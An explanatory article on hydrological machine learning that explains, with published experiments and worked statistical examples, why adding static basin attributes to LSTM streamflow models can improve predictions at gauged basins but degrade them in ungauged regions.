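# Why adding input attributes can make a learned model generalise worse to new regions

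## What it means for a model to work in a new region

Scientists and public agencies use machine learning to predict how much water a river will carry tomorrow, which crop grows in a field, or how high incomes are in a district. Such a model learns from places where someone has measured the answer, and people then apply it to places where nobody has. Besides inputs that change from day to day, such as the weather, the model often receives fixed facts about each place, such as its slope or soil. These facts usually make predictions more accurate in and around the places that supplied the training data, but they can make predictions less accurate in a distant region.

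In *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*, Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020) trained a neural network to predict the daily flow of several hundred rivers in the United States. They scored it by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's mean flow. On rivers from the training data, in later years, the network reached a median score of 0.58 from the weather alone and 0.74 when it also received descriptions of the land. The researchers then removed every river in the Southwest from the training data and tested the network there. With the full set of descriptions, the best of four versions scored 0.17, and the full set did worse than five descriptions or none. A network whose training data included the Southwest scored 0.74 there, so the rivers themselves do not explain the low score. No selection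 of inputs did best in every region, so leaving out the descriptions is not a general solution.

A *place* is one unit with its own inputs and its own answer. For river flow, it is a basin, the land that drains past one measuring station. In other problems it may be a well or a field. A *region* is a large contiguous area containing many places. The seven regions in the experiment described above have an average area of about 1.26 million square kilometres, several thousand times that of a typical basin in the data.

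An *attribute* is an input that describes a place and does not change over time, such as slope, soil type or mean rainfall. A *forcing* is an input that does change, such as daily rainfall or temperature. The term comes from hydrology, where the weather drives, or forces, the river. The distinction is partly a convention. Forests grow and burn, but forest cover is treated as an attribute when a dataset records only one forest fraction per basin. Mean rainfall is also an attribute, even though it summarises a forcing. The *input set* is the set of attributes and forcings that a model is trained with.

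### The CAMELS dataset

Much of the evidence on river flow comes from one collection, CAMELS (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies; a "catchment" is a basin). *The CAMELS data set* (Addor, Newman and colleagues, 2017) adds attributes for 671 basins across the contiguous United States to existing daily records of weather and flow. People have altered these basins little, so results on CAMELS describe fairly natural rivers rather than heavily dammed ones. The six classes of attributes are topography, climate, streamflow, land cover, soil and geology. The streamflow class summarises the flow record itself, so it can't be used as an input where nobody has measured the flow.

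Most studies report results on 531 of the 671 basins. The subset leaves out basins larger than 2,000 square kilometres and those for which two methods of calculating the area disagree by more than 10%. Addor and colleagues found disagreements above 10% in 62 basins, and above 100% in eight of them. Hydrologists divide the measured flow by the basin's area to get a depth of water, so an error in the area makes the quantity the model has to predict wrong too. Large basins are a problem because each attribute is an average over the whole basin, and an average describes a large and varied basin poorly.

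### How a recurrent network takes in attributes

The usual model in these studies is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The LSTM in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) predicts a day's flow from the weather of that day and the 269 days before it. Its memory, called the cell state, consists of 256 numbers that are loosely comparable to the stores of snow and groundwater in a real basin.

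On each day *t* the network first works out how much of its memory to keep:

f[t] = σ(W x[t] + U h[t−1] + b)

Here x[t] is the list of inputs for the day and h[t−1] is the network's output from the day before. W, U and b are weights that training sets once for all basins together. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that f[t], the forget gate, gives the share of each memory cell that survives the day. An input gate i[t] and an output gate o[t] have the same form with weights of their own, and so does the new content g[t], except that tanh replaces σ. The network then updates its memory and its output:

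c[t] = f[t] ⊙ c[t−1] + i[t] ⊙ g[t]

h[t] = o[t] ⊙ tanh(c[t])

The sign ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. A last layer turns the final h into a figure for the flow.

This design has no separate input for attributes that stay fixed, so the common solution is to append them to the forcings and repeat them at every time step. Kratzert and colleagues used five forcings and 27 attributes, so x[t] held 32 numbers, 27 of which were the same on all 270 days.

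A line of algebra shows what the repetition does. Split x[t] into the forcings d[t] and the attributes a, and split W to match. The forget gate becomes

f[t] = σ(W₁ d[t] + U h[t−1] + [W₂ a + b])

The part in square brackets is constant within a basin, so the attributes give every gate a set point specific to that basin. The network can therefore remember the same storm for longer in one basin than in another. Without attributes, all basins share one set point, and the network can distinguish them only by their weather. In a new region, the network applies the same W₂ to whatever attributes it receives, including combinations that no training basin had and for which training never corrected the result.

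Attributes greatly improve predictions at known basins. Kratzert and colleagues found that they raised the median score of a single LSTM from 0.59 to 0.73 and cut the number of basins scoring zero or less from 28 to 2. They also built a variant in which the attributes enter only through the input gate, which makes their effect easier to inspect. Its median score was 0.71.

### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

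The score compares a model's squared errors with those of a very plain rival, the mean of the observed flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Qm[t] − Qo[t])² / Σ(Qo[t] − Q̄o)²

Qm[t] is the modelled flow on day *t*, Qo[t] the observed flow, and Q̄o the mean of the observed flows over the test period. Take five invented days with a small flood in the middle, and two models:

| Day | Observed | Model A | Squared error, A | Model B | Squared error, B | Squared distance of observed flow from its mean |
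|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Sum | 25 | | 11 | | 33 | 40 |

The observed mean is 25 / 5 = 5. Model A scores 1 − 11/40 = 0.725 and model B scores 1 − 33/40 = 0.175, close to the scores of 0.74 and 0.17 in the Southwest. Model A predicts the flood but underestimates its size, while model B misses it almost entirely. Predicting 5 every day would score 0, and predicting 9 every day would score −2.

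Because the score squares errors, it gives floods great weight. Nine of model A's eleven error points come from a single day. The score also has no lower limit, so a few terrible basins can drag down an average, and researchers usually report the median over basins instead. For the LSTM without attributes that Kratzert and colleagues tested, the median was 0.59 but the mean only 0.39. A median can hide the terrible basins, so it is useful to report the number of failures as well. Where there is no measuring station, a score of 0 is less trivial than it sounds, because the mean flow is unknown too.

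### Three tests of increasing difficulty

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test data differ from the training data. In the easiest test, only the years differ. The model trains on all the basins in one period and predicts the same basins in another, so its training data already include examples of how each basin responds to rain.

In a *random hold-out test*, researchers set aside some basins at random, train the model on the rest and test it on the ones they set aside. Hydrologists call this prediction in ungauged basins (PUB). A gauge is a station that measures flow. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, divided the CAMELS basins into ten random groups and held out each group in turn. They describe the test as spatial interpolation because training basins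 always surround the test basins.

A *region hold-out test* removes a whole region from the training data and tests the model there. Hydrologists call this prediction in ungauged regions (PUR). Feng, Beck and colleagues divided the country into seven contiguous regions and held out each in turn. The same kind of LSTM, with the same weather data, had a median score of 0.65 in the random test and 0.55 in the regional one. Both tests used training and test data from the same ten years, so changes in weather patterns over time cannot explain the drop. Holding out a region removes somewhat more data than holding out a tenth of the basins, which may account for a little of it.

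More recent models score higher on all three tests, but their scores still fall in the same order. In *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) averaged the predictions of LSTMs with those of partly physical models. The median score was about 0.83 for new years, 0.79 for random hold-out and 0.70 for region hold-out. The score for an average of LSTMs alone fell further, from 0.81 for new years to 0.66 for region hold-out.

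In both spatial tests the model has never seen the test basin, but only in the first has it seen the basin's neighbours. If researchers hold out one basin in Vermont, the training data still contain others nearby with similar hills, soils and snow. Feng, Lawson and Shen point out that a neural network tends to give similar predictions for similar inputs, so it can do well in Vermont by predicting flows like those of neighbouring basins, without having learned how slope or soil governs flow in general. If researchers hold out all of New England, the training data no longer contain those neighbours. The journal version of the study, *Mitigating Prediction Error of Deep Learning Streamflow Models in Large Data‐Sparse Regions* (2021), calls the regional problem "drastically more difficult".

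Even so, random hold-out remains a common test. *Better data or better architecture* (Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used it on the 531 CAMELS basins and raised the median from 0.69 to 0.726, mainly by supplying better attributes. This suggests that better attributes help in an unmeasured basin among measured ones, but it doesn't show what the same attributes would do in a region without any measurements.

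### What can go wrong between one region and another

*Overfitting* means fitting chance or local features of the training data that do not recur in new data. Suppose only three of 500 training basins have very deep soil, and all three happened to have a drought during the training years. A flexible model may learn that deep soil means little flow. It will then score well on those three basins but badly on a new basin with deep soil. Training on more basins with deep soil would correct the mistake.

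A *spurious correlation* is a link between input and target that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose a model learns to identify crops in a mountainous region where farmers grow maize only on the irrigated valley floors. Low elevation is a reliable sign of maize there, but it is useless on a high plateau where farmers irrigate everywhere. More data from the first region would not correct the problem, and a random hold-out test within that region would not expose it, because the link holds in the added and held-out fields too.

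Both faults become visible when the data change. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x stands for the inputs and y for the target, the data have a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). The first factor is how common each combination of inputs is, and the second is how likely each target is given those inputs. Either factor can differ in a new region.

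In a *covariate shift*, only the input distribution P(x) differs. A model trained on basins with 1,000 to 2,000 millimetres of rain a year may have to predict for basins with 300. The same physical laws govern soil and water in both, but the training data cover only wet conditions, so the model has to extrapolate to dry ones.

With a *changed relation*, also called concept shift, P(y | x) differs between regions, so the same inputs go with different targets. Two basins may have identical slope, soil and rainfall while one lies on limestone full of caves, where much of the rain disappears underground. If the inputs don't describe the rock, no model can predict correctly for both basins, however much data it has from one of them.

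The kind of shift between regions depends partly on which inputs the model uses. If we add the share of limestone as an attribute, the two basins no longer have the same inputs. The relation between inputs and output may then hold in both regions, leaving a covariate shift because the new region has more limestone than the model has seen. An added attribute can therefore reveal a difference between regions that the other inputs miss, but it also adds another way for any new place to fall outside the training data.

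## Streamflow in regions without gauges: no attribute set always won

Each region has to be tested separately to see whether an added attribute helps more than it risks hurting. Feng and colleagues did this in the 2020 experiment in which the network failed in the Southwest. They varied the held-out region and the input set independently, so their results show whether any one input set was safe in every region.

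### Seven regions and three input sets

Official maps divide the United States into large drainage areas. The researchers merged neighbouring areas into seven regions with similar numbers of CAMELS basins. They deliberately ignored climate zones and landscape types when drawing the borders, because gaps in real measurements often don't follow natural boundaries either. Gauges were sparse in every region, at 4.4 to 21 per 100,000 square kilometres.

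For each region in turn, an LSTM was trained on the basins of the other six regions and then used to predict daily flow in the seventh. Training used data from October 1985 to September 1995, and testing used the next ten years. A reference network was trained on all 671 basins and tested on the same later years. The change of period therefore affects both networks and can't explain the gap between them.

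All versions of the network received the same kinds of daily weather data. The full input set added 26 attributes, of which 17 described topography, land cover, soil and geology and nine were climate averages. A smaller set added only five: slope, area, forest fraction, soil porosity and the maximum amount of water the soil can hold. The third set added none. The researchers trained each version six times with different random seeds and averaged the six predictions before scoring them. Averaging removes much of the chance variation between training runs, so a large difference between input sets is more likely to come from the inputs.

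Some versions also received a *flow duration curve* for each basin, which shows how often the river's flow reaches or exceeds each level. For example, the flow might be above 2 cubic metres per second on 90% of days and above 50 on 1% of days. The curve contains no dates, so it doesn't show how the river responded to a particular storm. Feng and colleagues call it a softer kind of data than a daily record, and it is often easier to get. Engineering handbooks have long published such curves, including regional ones for areas with few measurements.

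### The Southwest and the Northwest

For basins in the training data, the attributes raised the median NSE by 0.16, and the full set also performed best in random hold-out tests. In held-out regions, the full-attribute network's median NSE fell by between 0.10 and 0.60, depending on the region, and by 0.22 on average.

The Southwest, where the loss was at least 0.57, raises that average a lot, so the average loss in the other six regions must have been about 0.16. That is still considerable, but it is a different problem from a model that is hardly better than predicting the mean.

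None of the four full-attribute versions scored above 0.17 in the Southwest, even though three of them used flow duration curves from the region's rivers.

Away from the coast, the Southwest is arid and groundwater dominates its hydrology. Feng and colleagues presume that geology strongly affects the rivers there and that the network had learned this effect wrongly from other regions. They argue that a universal relation between attributes and flow would have held in the Southwest too. The reference network's good score there only partly supports their argument, because that network had trained on the basins it was predicting and may not have learned a general relation either.

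Fewer attributes are not always safer, even though a network can't learn a false relation with an attribute it never receives. Both smaller input sets did better in the Southwest, but in the Northwest the five-attribute network's median score fell below 0.3, and its scores varied widely from basin to basin. The network received the daily weather, but none of its five attributes describes climate. That may have mattered in the Northwest, which includes the Rocky Mountains and has large differences in precipitation.

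In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues gave an LSTM 35 attributes, and its two best held-out regions were the Northwest and the Northeast, with median scores close to 0.6 or higher. They describe this as consistent with the earlier experiment. The weather data and the years were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference from a score below 0.3 is large. Someone who saw only the results from the larger input set would have thought the Northwest was one of the safest regions in the country for prediction.

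In the remaining five regions, the network without attributes had the lowest median, and whether the five-attribute or full-attribute network did best varied by region. Removing all attributes would therefore have improved predictions in the Southwest but worsened them in most of the country.

### Why the researchers could not predict the failures

Feng and colleagues explain the failures mainly by overfitting. Their training data may not have contained enough combinations of attributes for the network to separate the effect of each one. Suppose that most of the dry basins in the training data lie on the flat Great Plains. The network can then fit their rivers' behaviour equally well as an effect of dryness or of flatness, but these two fits give different predictions in a region that is both dry and mountainous. With 26 attributes there are many such ambiguities, and a few hundred basins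 are too few to resolve them all.

This explanation fits the Southwest well, where the largest input set did worst, but it fits the Northwest less well. The researchers suggest that the network may have overfitted some of the five attributes too. That is possible, but it leaves the explanation with little practical use. If five attributes can be too many in a region where 26 work well, we can't predict which network will fail from the number of attributes. The researchers acknowledge that "it is challenging to anticipate when the model would deteriorate badly".

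In 2023, Feng and colleagues conjectured that a purely data-driven model such as an LSTM can make large errors when a region with diverse landscapes is missing from the training data. The Southwest, the Northwest and one other region have very diverse landscapes, whereas several of the others consist of more uniform forest or prairie. Both regions where an input set failed badly are among those three, but the conjecture doesn't explain why the full set failed in one and the five-attribute set in the other.

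### Averaging over input sets

If nobody can tell in advance which input set will fail, one option is to use several. Feng and colleagues averaged the daily flows predicted for a region by all 18 networks, six for each of the three input sets, and called the result an input-selection ensemble.

The arithmetic of averaging explains both what such an ensemble can do and where it falls short. Let Q₁ to Q_K be the flows that K models predict for one day, Qe their average and Qo the observed flow. Then

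(Qe − Qo)² = (1/K) Σ (Q_k − Qo)² − (1/K) Σ (Q_k − Qe)²

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the models. The second measures how much they disagree, and it can't be negative. The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the average of the squared errors, and for a given average squared error, averaging helps more when the models disagree more. Since every model in a basin is scored against the same observed flows, the NSE of the ensemble in that basin is at least the mean of its members' scores, though it may not beat the best member.

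The invented models A and B, which scored 0.725 and 0.175 on a five-day flood, show the difference. Their average predicts flows of 3.5, 5, 6.5, 6 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 19.5, which gives a score of 1 − 19.5/40, or about 0.51. This is better than the mean of the two scores, 0.45, but much worse than model A alone. Both models underestimate the peak, so averaging can't correct it. If B instead predicted 1, 4, 13, 6 and 2, it would overestimate wherever A underestimates and underestimate wherever A overestimates. It would score 0.725, the same as A, but the average of the two would match the observed flow exactly and score 1.

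Networks with different input sets have to represent differences between basins in different ways, so their errors should be less alike than those of networks that differ only in their random seeds. Consistent with this, the ensemble did better than its best member in five of the seven regions. Its average gain over the full-attribute network was 0.032, which is small compared with the average loss of 0.22 from holding out a region.

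The stronger argument for the ensemble is that its lowest scores tended to be higher than those of its individual members, and it did not perform exceptionally badly in any region. The 2021 journal version, *Mitigating Prediction Error of Deep Learning Streamflow Models in Large Data‐Sparse Regions*, likewise reports that the ensemble "greatly reduced catastrophic failures".

The two exceptions were the Southwest and the Northwest, where the best input set used alone did better than the ensemble. An input set that fails badly still supplies a third of the average, so it can pull the ensemble below its best member. But without flow measurements from the region, a hydrologist had no evident way of knowing which set was best, and a wrong choice would have reduced accuracy far more than using the ensemble did.

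### What the flow duration curves added

Feng and colleagues turned each flow duration curve into 100 numbers. A small convolutional network, which detects patterns in neighbouring values, condensed these into a few features that the LSTM took as inputs alongside the weather and the attributes. The researchers tested this with curves for all basins in the held-out region, for a third of them and for a tenth. A basin without its own curve received the curve of the nearest basin that had one. With curves for only a tenth of the basins, the region with the fewest gauges had less than one curve per 200,000 square kilometres.

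For basins in the training data, the curves helped only when the attributes were missing. They raised the median of the network without attributes from 0.58 to 0.66 but made practically no difference to the full-attribute network. In held-out regions, they also improved the ensemble:

| Basins in the held-out region with their own curve | Median NSE of the ensemble | Median KGE of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
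| None | 0.568 | 0.556 |
| One in ten | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| One in three | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.619 |

The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) is another score on which 1 is perfect. It combines the correlation between predicted and observed flow with the errors in the mean and in the variability. The preprint compares these values with a median KGE of about 0.46, the best published result for conventional models on basins worldwide, which came from an easier random hold-out test. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even a weakened LSTM may be the best model available for a region without gauges.

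The gain from the curves depended on the input set. Across the regions, a full supply of curves raised the median of the network without attributes by 0.079 on average and that of the five-attribute network by 0.083, but that of the full-attribute network by only 0.033. Feng and colleagues think that the full-attribute network had learned to rely on its 26 attributes and so gave the curves little weight. This did no harm during training, because the attributes and the daily flow records already contained the information in the curves. In a new region, the attributes became unreliable while the curves remained informative, but the network still gave most weight to the attributes. Extra attributes can thus keep a network from making full use of a better input, as well as mislead it directly.

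The researchers trust the curves more because the curves describe flow itself. The relationship between a summary of a river's flow and its daily flow is similar everywhere, whereas the effect of slope or soil depends on many other conditions. A network with curves and no attributes was more robust, but it lacked information that only the attributes supply.

The convolutional network extracted a feature that closely resembled the baseflow index, the share of a river's flow that comes from slow sources such as groundwater, without being trained to calculate it. The feature evidently helped predict flow, which suggests that the other inputs describe groundwater poorly. The curves improved the predictions in six of the seven regions, and in four of them the ensemble clearly benefited even when only a tenth of the basins had a curve.

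The curves must be derived from flow measurements, so a region that has them is at least partly measured. The journal version also tested a satellite-based record of soil moisture, which needs no river gauges.

### A second test on 363 catchments

In 2024, Yu, Jiang and colleagues used the same seven regions to study why attributes help in places without measurements (*Deciphering the Mechanism of Better Predictions of Regional LSTM Models*). They trained LSTMs on 363 CAMELS catchments with either 24 attributes or none, ran each version five times and took the median of the five predictions.

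The median NSE in held-out regions was 0.568 without attributes and 0.599 with them. This suggests a modest benefit, in line with the five regions where attributes had helped in the earlier experiment, but the evidence from individual catchments is weaker. Attributes improved the score in 192 catchments and did not improve it in the other 171. If attributes made no difference and each catchment independently had an even chance of improving, 192 or more would improve about one time in seven.

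The typical change was also smaller than the 0.031 difference between the two medians. When Yu and colleagues calculated the change in each catchment separately, the median was only 0.009. The two figures can differ because the catchment in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the other. The changes in individual catchments are more relevant to someone predicting one particular river in an unmeasured region. By that measure, adding attributes is only slightly more likely to improve the prediction than to worsen it.

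The choice of catchments probably made the test easier. Yu and colleagues kept only those where less than 30% of precipitation falls as snow and where a conventional model reaches an NSE of at least 0.5. Both rules were reasonable, because the study relied on an existing river classification that used the same limits. But they exclude many of the places where a network is likely to fail badly, including snowy mountain basins like those in the Northwest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the usual effect of attributes than of severe failures. Even on these catchments, the lower quartile of the LSTMs' scores was below that of conventional models fitted to each catchment's own records, and Yu and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are not yet robust in held-out regions.

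Their main hypothesis was that attributes let a network recognise how a river's flow arises, for example from rain running off hard ground or groundwater seeping out slowly, and apply what it learned from similar rivers. To test this, they sorted the catchments into eight classes by flow behaviour. For each class in a held-out region, they trained a separate network without attributes, using only catchments of that class in other regions. This raised the median to 0.616 and improved predictions for 216 catchments, 132 of which had also improved with attributes. Across all catchments, the gains from the two methods correlated at 0.61. The researchers take this agreement as indirect support for their hypothesis.

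The support is weaker than it looks, because both gains are measured against the same baseline, the network without attributes. Where that network happened to do badly, both alternatives appear to be improvements. If the random variation in all three sets of scores were independent and equally large, the two gains would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the methods had nothing in common. The correlation of 0.61 is only a little higher.

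The eight classes depend on flow records, which don't exist in an unmeasured region, so in the same experiment Yu and colleagues also grouped the catchments by their attributes alone. Training a separate network for each group gave a median of 0.570, almost the same as one network trained on all catchments without attributes. Catchments with similar attributes evidently did not have similar enough rivers for the grouping to help, which casts doubt on how informative the attributes are.

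All three main versions predicted the size of high flows well, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between predicted and observed values, but they differed on low flows. For the baseflow index, the correlation was 0.09 without attributes, 0.27 with them and 0.73 when the researchers trained by flow class. The attributes thus contained some information about groundwater, but far less than the rivers' own records did. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' explanation for the Southwest, where groundwater matters most.

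### Limits of the two experiments

Seven regions are too few to estimate how often an input set fails. The full set collapsed in one of them. Even if the regions were a random sample, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate would run from below 1% to almost 60%. Drawing the borders elsewhere would also change which landscapes are missing from the training data, and might produce different failures. Averaging over six random seeds does not reduce this uncertainty, because the training data for all six networks has the same gap.

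The experiments are also little help in judging individual attributes. There are 65,780 ways to choose five attributes from 26, and Feng and colleagues tested one of them. The poor result in the Northwest might come from using only five attributes or from the particular five used. In the Southwest, all 26 attributes were added together, so we can't tell from the scores which ones were harmful. We also can't tell whether the cause was overfitting or a changed relation, since either could produce a low score in a new region. That would take further tests, for example with more training basins, which should help only against overfitting.

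All the basins are in the United States, where rivers and land are unusually well documented. The regions that most need such predictions include large parts of Africa, Asia and South America, and many of them also lack good data on soils and aquifers. A network applied there would be using less accurate attributes in landscapes unlike those it was trained on, so the American results may well understate the risk. The test by Yu and colleagues doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it used the same dataset and regional borders.

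## Too many attributes for too few places

Ten years of daily flow from 531 basins come to about 1.9 million records, but those records contain only 531 values of mean slope, because a basin has the same slope every day. A model can use all the records to learn how rivers respond to rain, but it can learn how slope changes that response only by comparing the 531 basins. It can therefore overfit to the basin attributes even when it has a very large number of daily records.

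Longer records do little to help. Take a target with one value per place, such as a river's mean flow. Part of its variation comes from features that no attribute describes, such as caves in the rock, and has variance τ². Day-to-day variation adds a further part with variance ω², which falls to ω²/T when we average T independent records. The noise in each place's value then has variance

σ² = τ² + ω²/T

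Suppose that σ² is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 with one year of records per place and 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 with ten years. The expected squared error of an estimated attribute effect is proportional to σ² and inversely proportional to the number of places. Ten times as many records per place therefore reduce this error by 9%, while ten times as many places reduce it by 90%.

### Fewer basins or fewer years

An early experiment varied both quantities. Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, trained the LSTM variant whose attributes enter only through the input gate. They always gave it 27 attributes but changed the number of basins and years. These are the median NSE scores:

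| Training basins | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 26 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 265 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 531 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

For the same number of records, extra years helped more than extra basins. Training on 265 basins over six years gave 0.71, while 531 basins over three years gave 0.68. Gauch and colleagues tested each model on its own training basins in other years, so this doesn't contradict the arithmetic above. A longer record of a basin helps with that task directly, whether or not the model knows what slope does in general. The median reached 0.63 even with 13 basins and 27 attributes, where the data can't separate the attributes' effects, so a respectable score at known basins is no evidence that a model has learned those effects.

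Gauch and colleagues took the gains from extra basins as a sign that the models learn relations between attributes and flow rather than merely overfitting. But they didn't test the models without the attributes or on new basins, so the gains could also have come from the models learning better in general how rain becomes flow.

The same experiment showed that fewer inputs work better with small datasets. With 13 basins and three years of data, the network did best with 10 days of past weather, while with the largest datasets it did best with 365. XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, consistently did worse with 100 days of weather than with 30. It treats each day's weather as separate inputs, so the longer history raised the number of inputs from 177 to 527.

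Funato and Sawada (2025), in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, tested an LSTM with attributes on new basins, using data from 87 basins in Japan. When the network trained on about 80 basins at a time, its median KGE at the remaining basins was 0.55. When it trained on 20 random basins, its median KGE at a fixed group of 17 others was −0.04. Predicting the mean flow every day would score about −0.41, so the network had learned something, but not much. They didn't test a version without attributes, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the attributes.

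Training on more basins may not improve predictions for every river. In *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models*, Qu, Ye and colleagues (2026) predicted 100 target basins with networks trained on between 100 and 670 other basins. In one version, only 16% of the targets had their best score with all 670, and about 60% had it with 400 or fewer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers compared seven training sizes, four of them no larger than 400, so chance alone would produce about 14% and 57% if size made no difference.

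### A worked example with two attributes

How many places a further attribute needs depends on how strongly it affects the target and how closely it follows the attributes already in the model. Suppose the target at each place is

y = θ₁·a₁ + θ₂·a₂ + noise

The noise has variance σ² and is independent between places. Both attributes are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the n training places, where their correlation is ρ. For example, a₁ might be mean rainfall and a₂ forest fraction. The model always includes a₁, and we have to decide whether to add a₂.

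Let r = a₂ − ρ·a₁, the part of a₂ that a₁ does not predict. Over the training places, r is uncorrelated with a₁ and the mean of r² is 1 − ρ². The target can be rewritten as

y = (θ₁ + ρθ₂)·a₁ + θ₂·r + noise

Ordinary least squares estimates the combined coefficient of a₁ equally well with or without r in the model, so the two models differ only in how they treat r. A model with a₂ has to estimate θ₂, and the estimate has variance σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). A model without a₂ in effect sets θ₂ to zero. If M is the mean of r² over the places where we apply the model, the added squared errors are

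with a₂: M · σ²/(n(1 − ρ²))

without a₂: M · θ₂²

These formulas are exact when the training places have exactly the stated variances and correlation. For a random sample of places, they hold approximately when n is large.

The two errors are equal when n = σ²/(θ₂²(1 − ρ²)). With ρ = 0.95, σ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, n is about 41 places. It would be 4 if the attributes were uncorrelated, and about 201 if their correlation were 0.99. The number of attributes alone is therefore a poor guide to whether there are too many.

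M cancels out of the break-even point, but it determines how much a mistake matters. Among places like the training ones, M is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. In a new region where the attributes have the same means and variances but are uncorrelated, M is 1 + 0.95², or about 1.9, which is 19.5 times as large.

| Training places | Home, with a₂ | Home, without a₂ | New region, with a₂ | New region, without a₂ |
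|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 41 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

With 20 places, adding a₂ raises the squared error by 0.026 at home and 0.50 in the new region. With 500 places, leaving it out raises the error by 0.022 at home and 0.44 in the new region. Noise that no model can predict adds 1 to the squared error everywhere, so either mistake would be hard to detect in a test at home, but both are serious in the new region.

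If the relation is unchanged and the model has the right form, a new region thus increases the error from a wrong choice of attributes but hardly changes which choice is right. This no longer holds if a₂ has a different effect in the new region. The example also shows that a large and a small input set can each fail badly for the same reason, as the full set did in the Southwest and the five-attribute set did in the Northwest. Attributes that vary together in the training data no longer do so in the new region, and the model then predicts badly because it estimated an attribute's effect poorly or left it out.

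### When a new region does change the right choice

M cancels exactly for a single attribute but may not cancel for a group. Suppose a₂ now has no correlation with the other attributes and an effect of 0.5, while a third attribute, a₃, has no effect but a correlation of 0.95 with a₁. With 50 training places, adding both attributes adds 0.04 to the error in the training region, while leaving both out adds 0.25. If a₃ is uncorrelated with a₁ in the new region, adding both adds 0.41 to the error there, while leaving both out still adds 0.25. Including the pair is therefore better in the training region but worse in the new one, even though the attributes' effects are the same in both. Including only a₂ would add 0.02 in either region. Feng and colleagues' full set may have combined useful attributes with harmful ones in this way.

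Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, prove a related result for linear models. They construct a case in which, however many training examples there are, extra inputs make predictions worse on average in some new region. The estimated coefficients always have a small error, which has a large effect on predictions where the extra inputs vary enormously. If a₂ is the only input added, this can't happen with more than 41 places, because a larger M increases the error from leaving a₂ out just as much. It can happen when the new region varies mainly in an input that has no effect, like a₃.

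The rule also fails when the relation is curved. Suppose that soil reduces a river's flood peak by one unit per metre of depth, but that soil below the first metre has no further effect. Suppose also that all soils in the training region are between zero and one metre deep. A straight line fits these data perfectly, but in a region with five metres of soil it predicts a reduction of 5 when the true reduction is 1. A model without soil depth predicts the average reduction in the training region, about 0.5, which is much closer. More training places from the same region would not help. A neural network can represent curves, but the training data contain no soils deep enough to show where this one flattens.

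### Neighbouring places count for less

The example assumed that the noise is independent between places. Neighbouring basins often share rock and soil that the attributes describe badly, so they tend to deviate from the model's predictions in the same direction. Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as an *effective sample size* (ESS), the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. Alegría, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data*, start from a widely used formula that Griffith published in 2005:

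ESS = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the correlation between places i and j. The ESS is n if all places are independent and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. Alegría and colleagues extend the formula to data with a whole curve at each location, which is roughly what a flow record is. They average the covariance between two curves over time and count each curve as one observation. If none of these averages is negative, the ESS can't exceed the number of locations, however long the curves are.

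*Clusters* of neighbouring places are a simple special case, which *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) also treats. If the places form equal groups of m neighbours with correlation κ inside each group and none between groups, the formula becomes

ESS = n / (1 + (m − 1)κ)

With 500 basins in 50 groups of ten and κ = 0.5, the ESS is about 91. Adding gauges within those 50 groups could never raise it above 100, so going higher would require gauges in new groups.

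This formula applies to estimating a mean. Other statistics need their own calculations, as *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) points out. For the coefficient of a₂, the divisor is 1 + (m − 1)κκᵣ, where κᵣ is the correlation of r between neighbours. If r varies independently between basins, as it might for basin area, κᵣ is 0 and the break-even point stays at 41 places. If r is the same throughout a group, as it nearly is for many climate averages, κᵣ is 1 and the break-even point rises to about 226. Climate attributes may therefore need far more basins than local ones.

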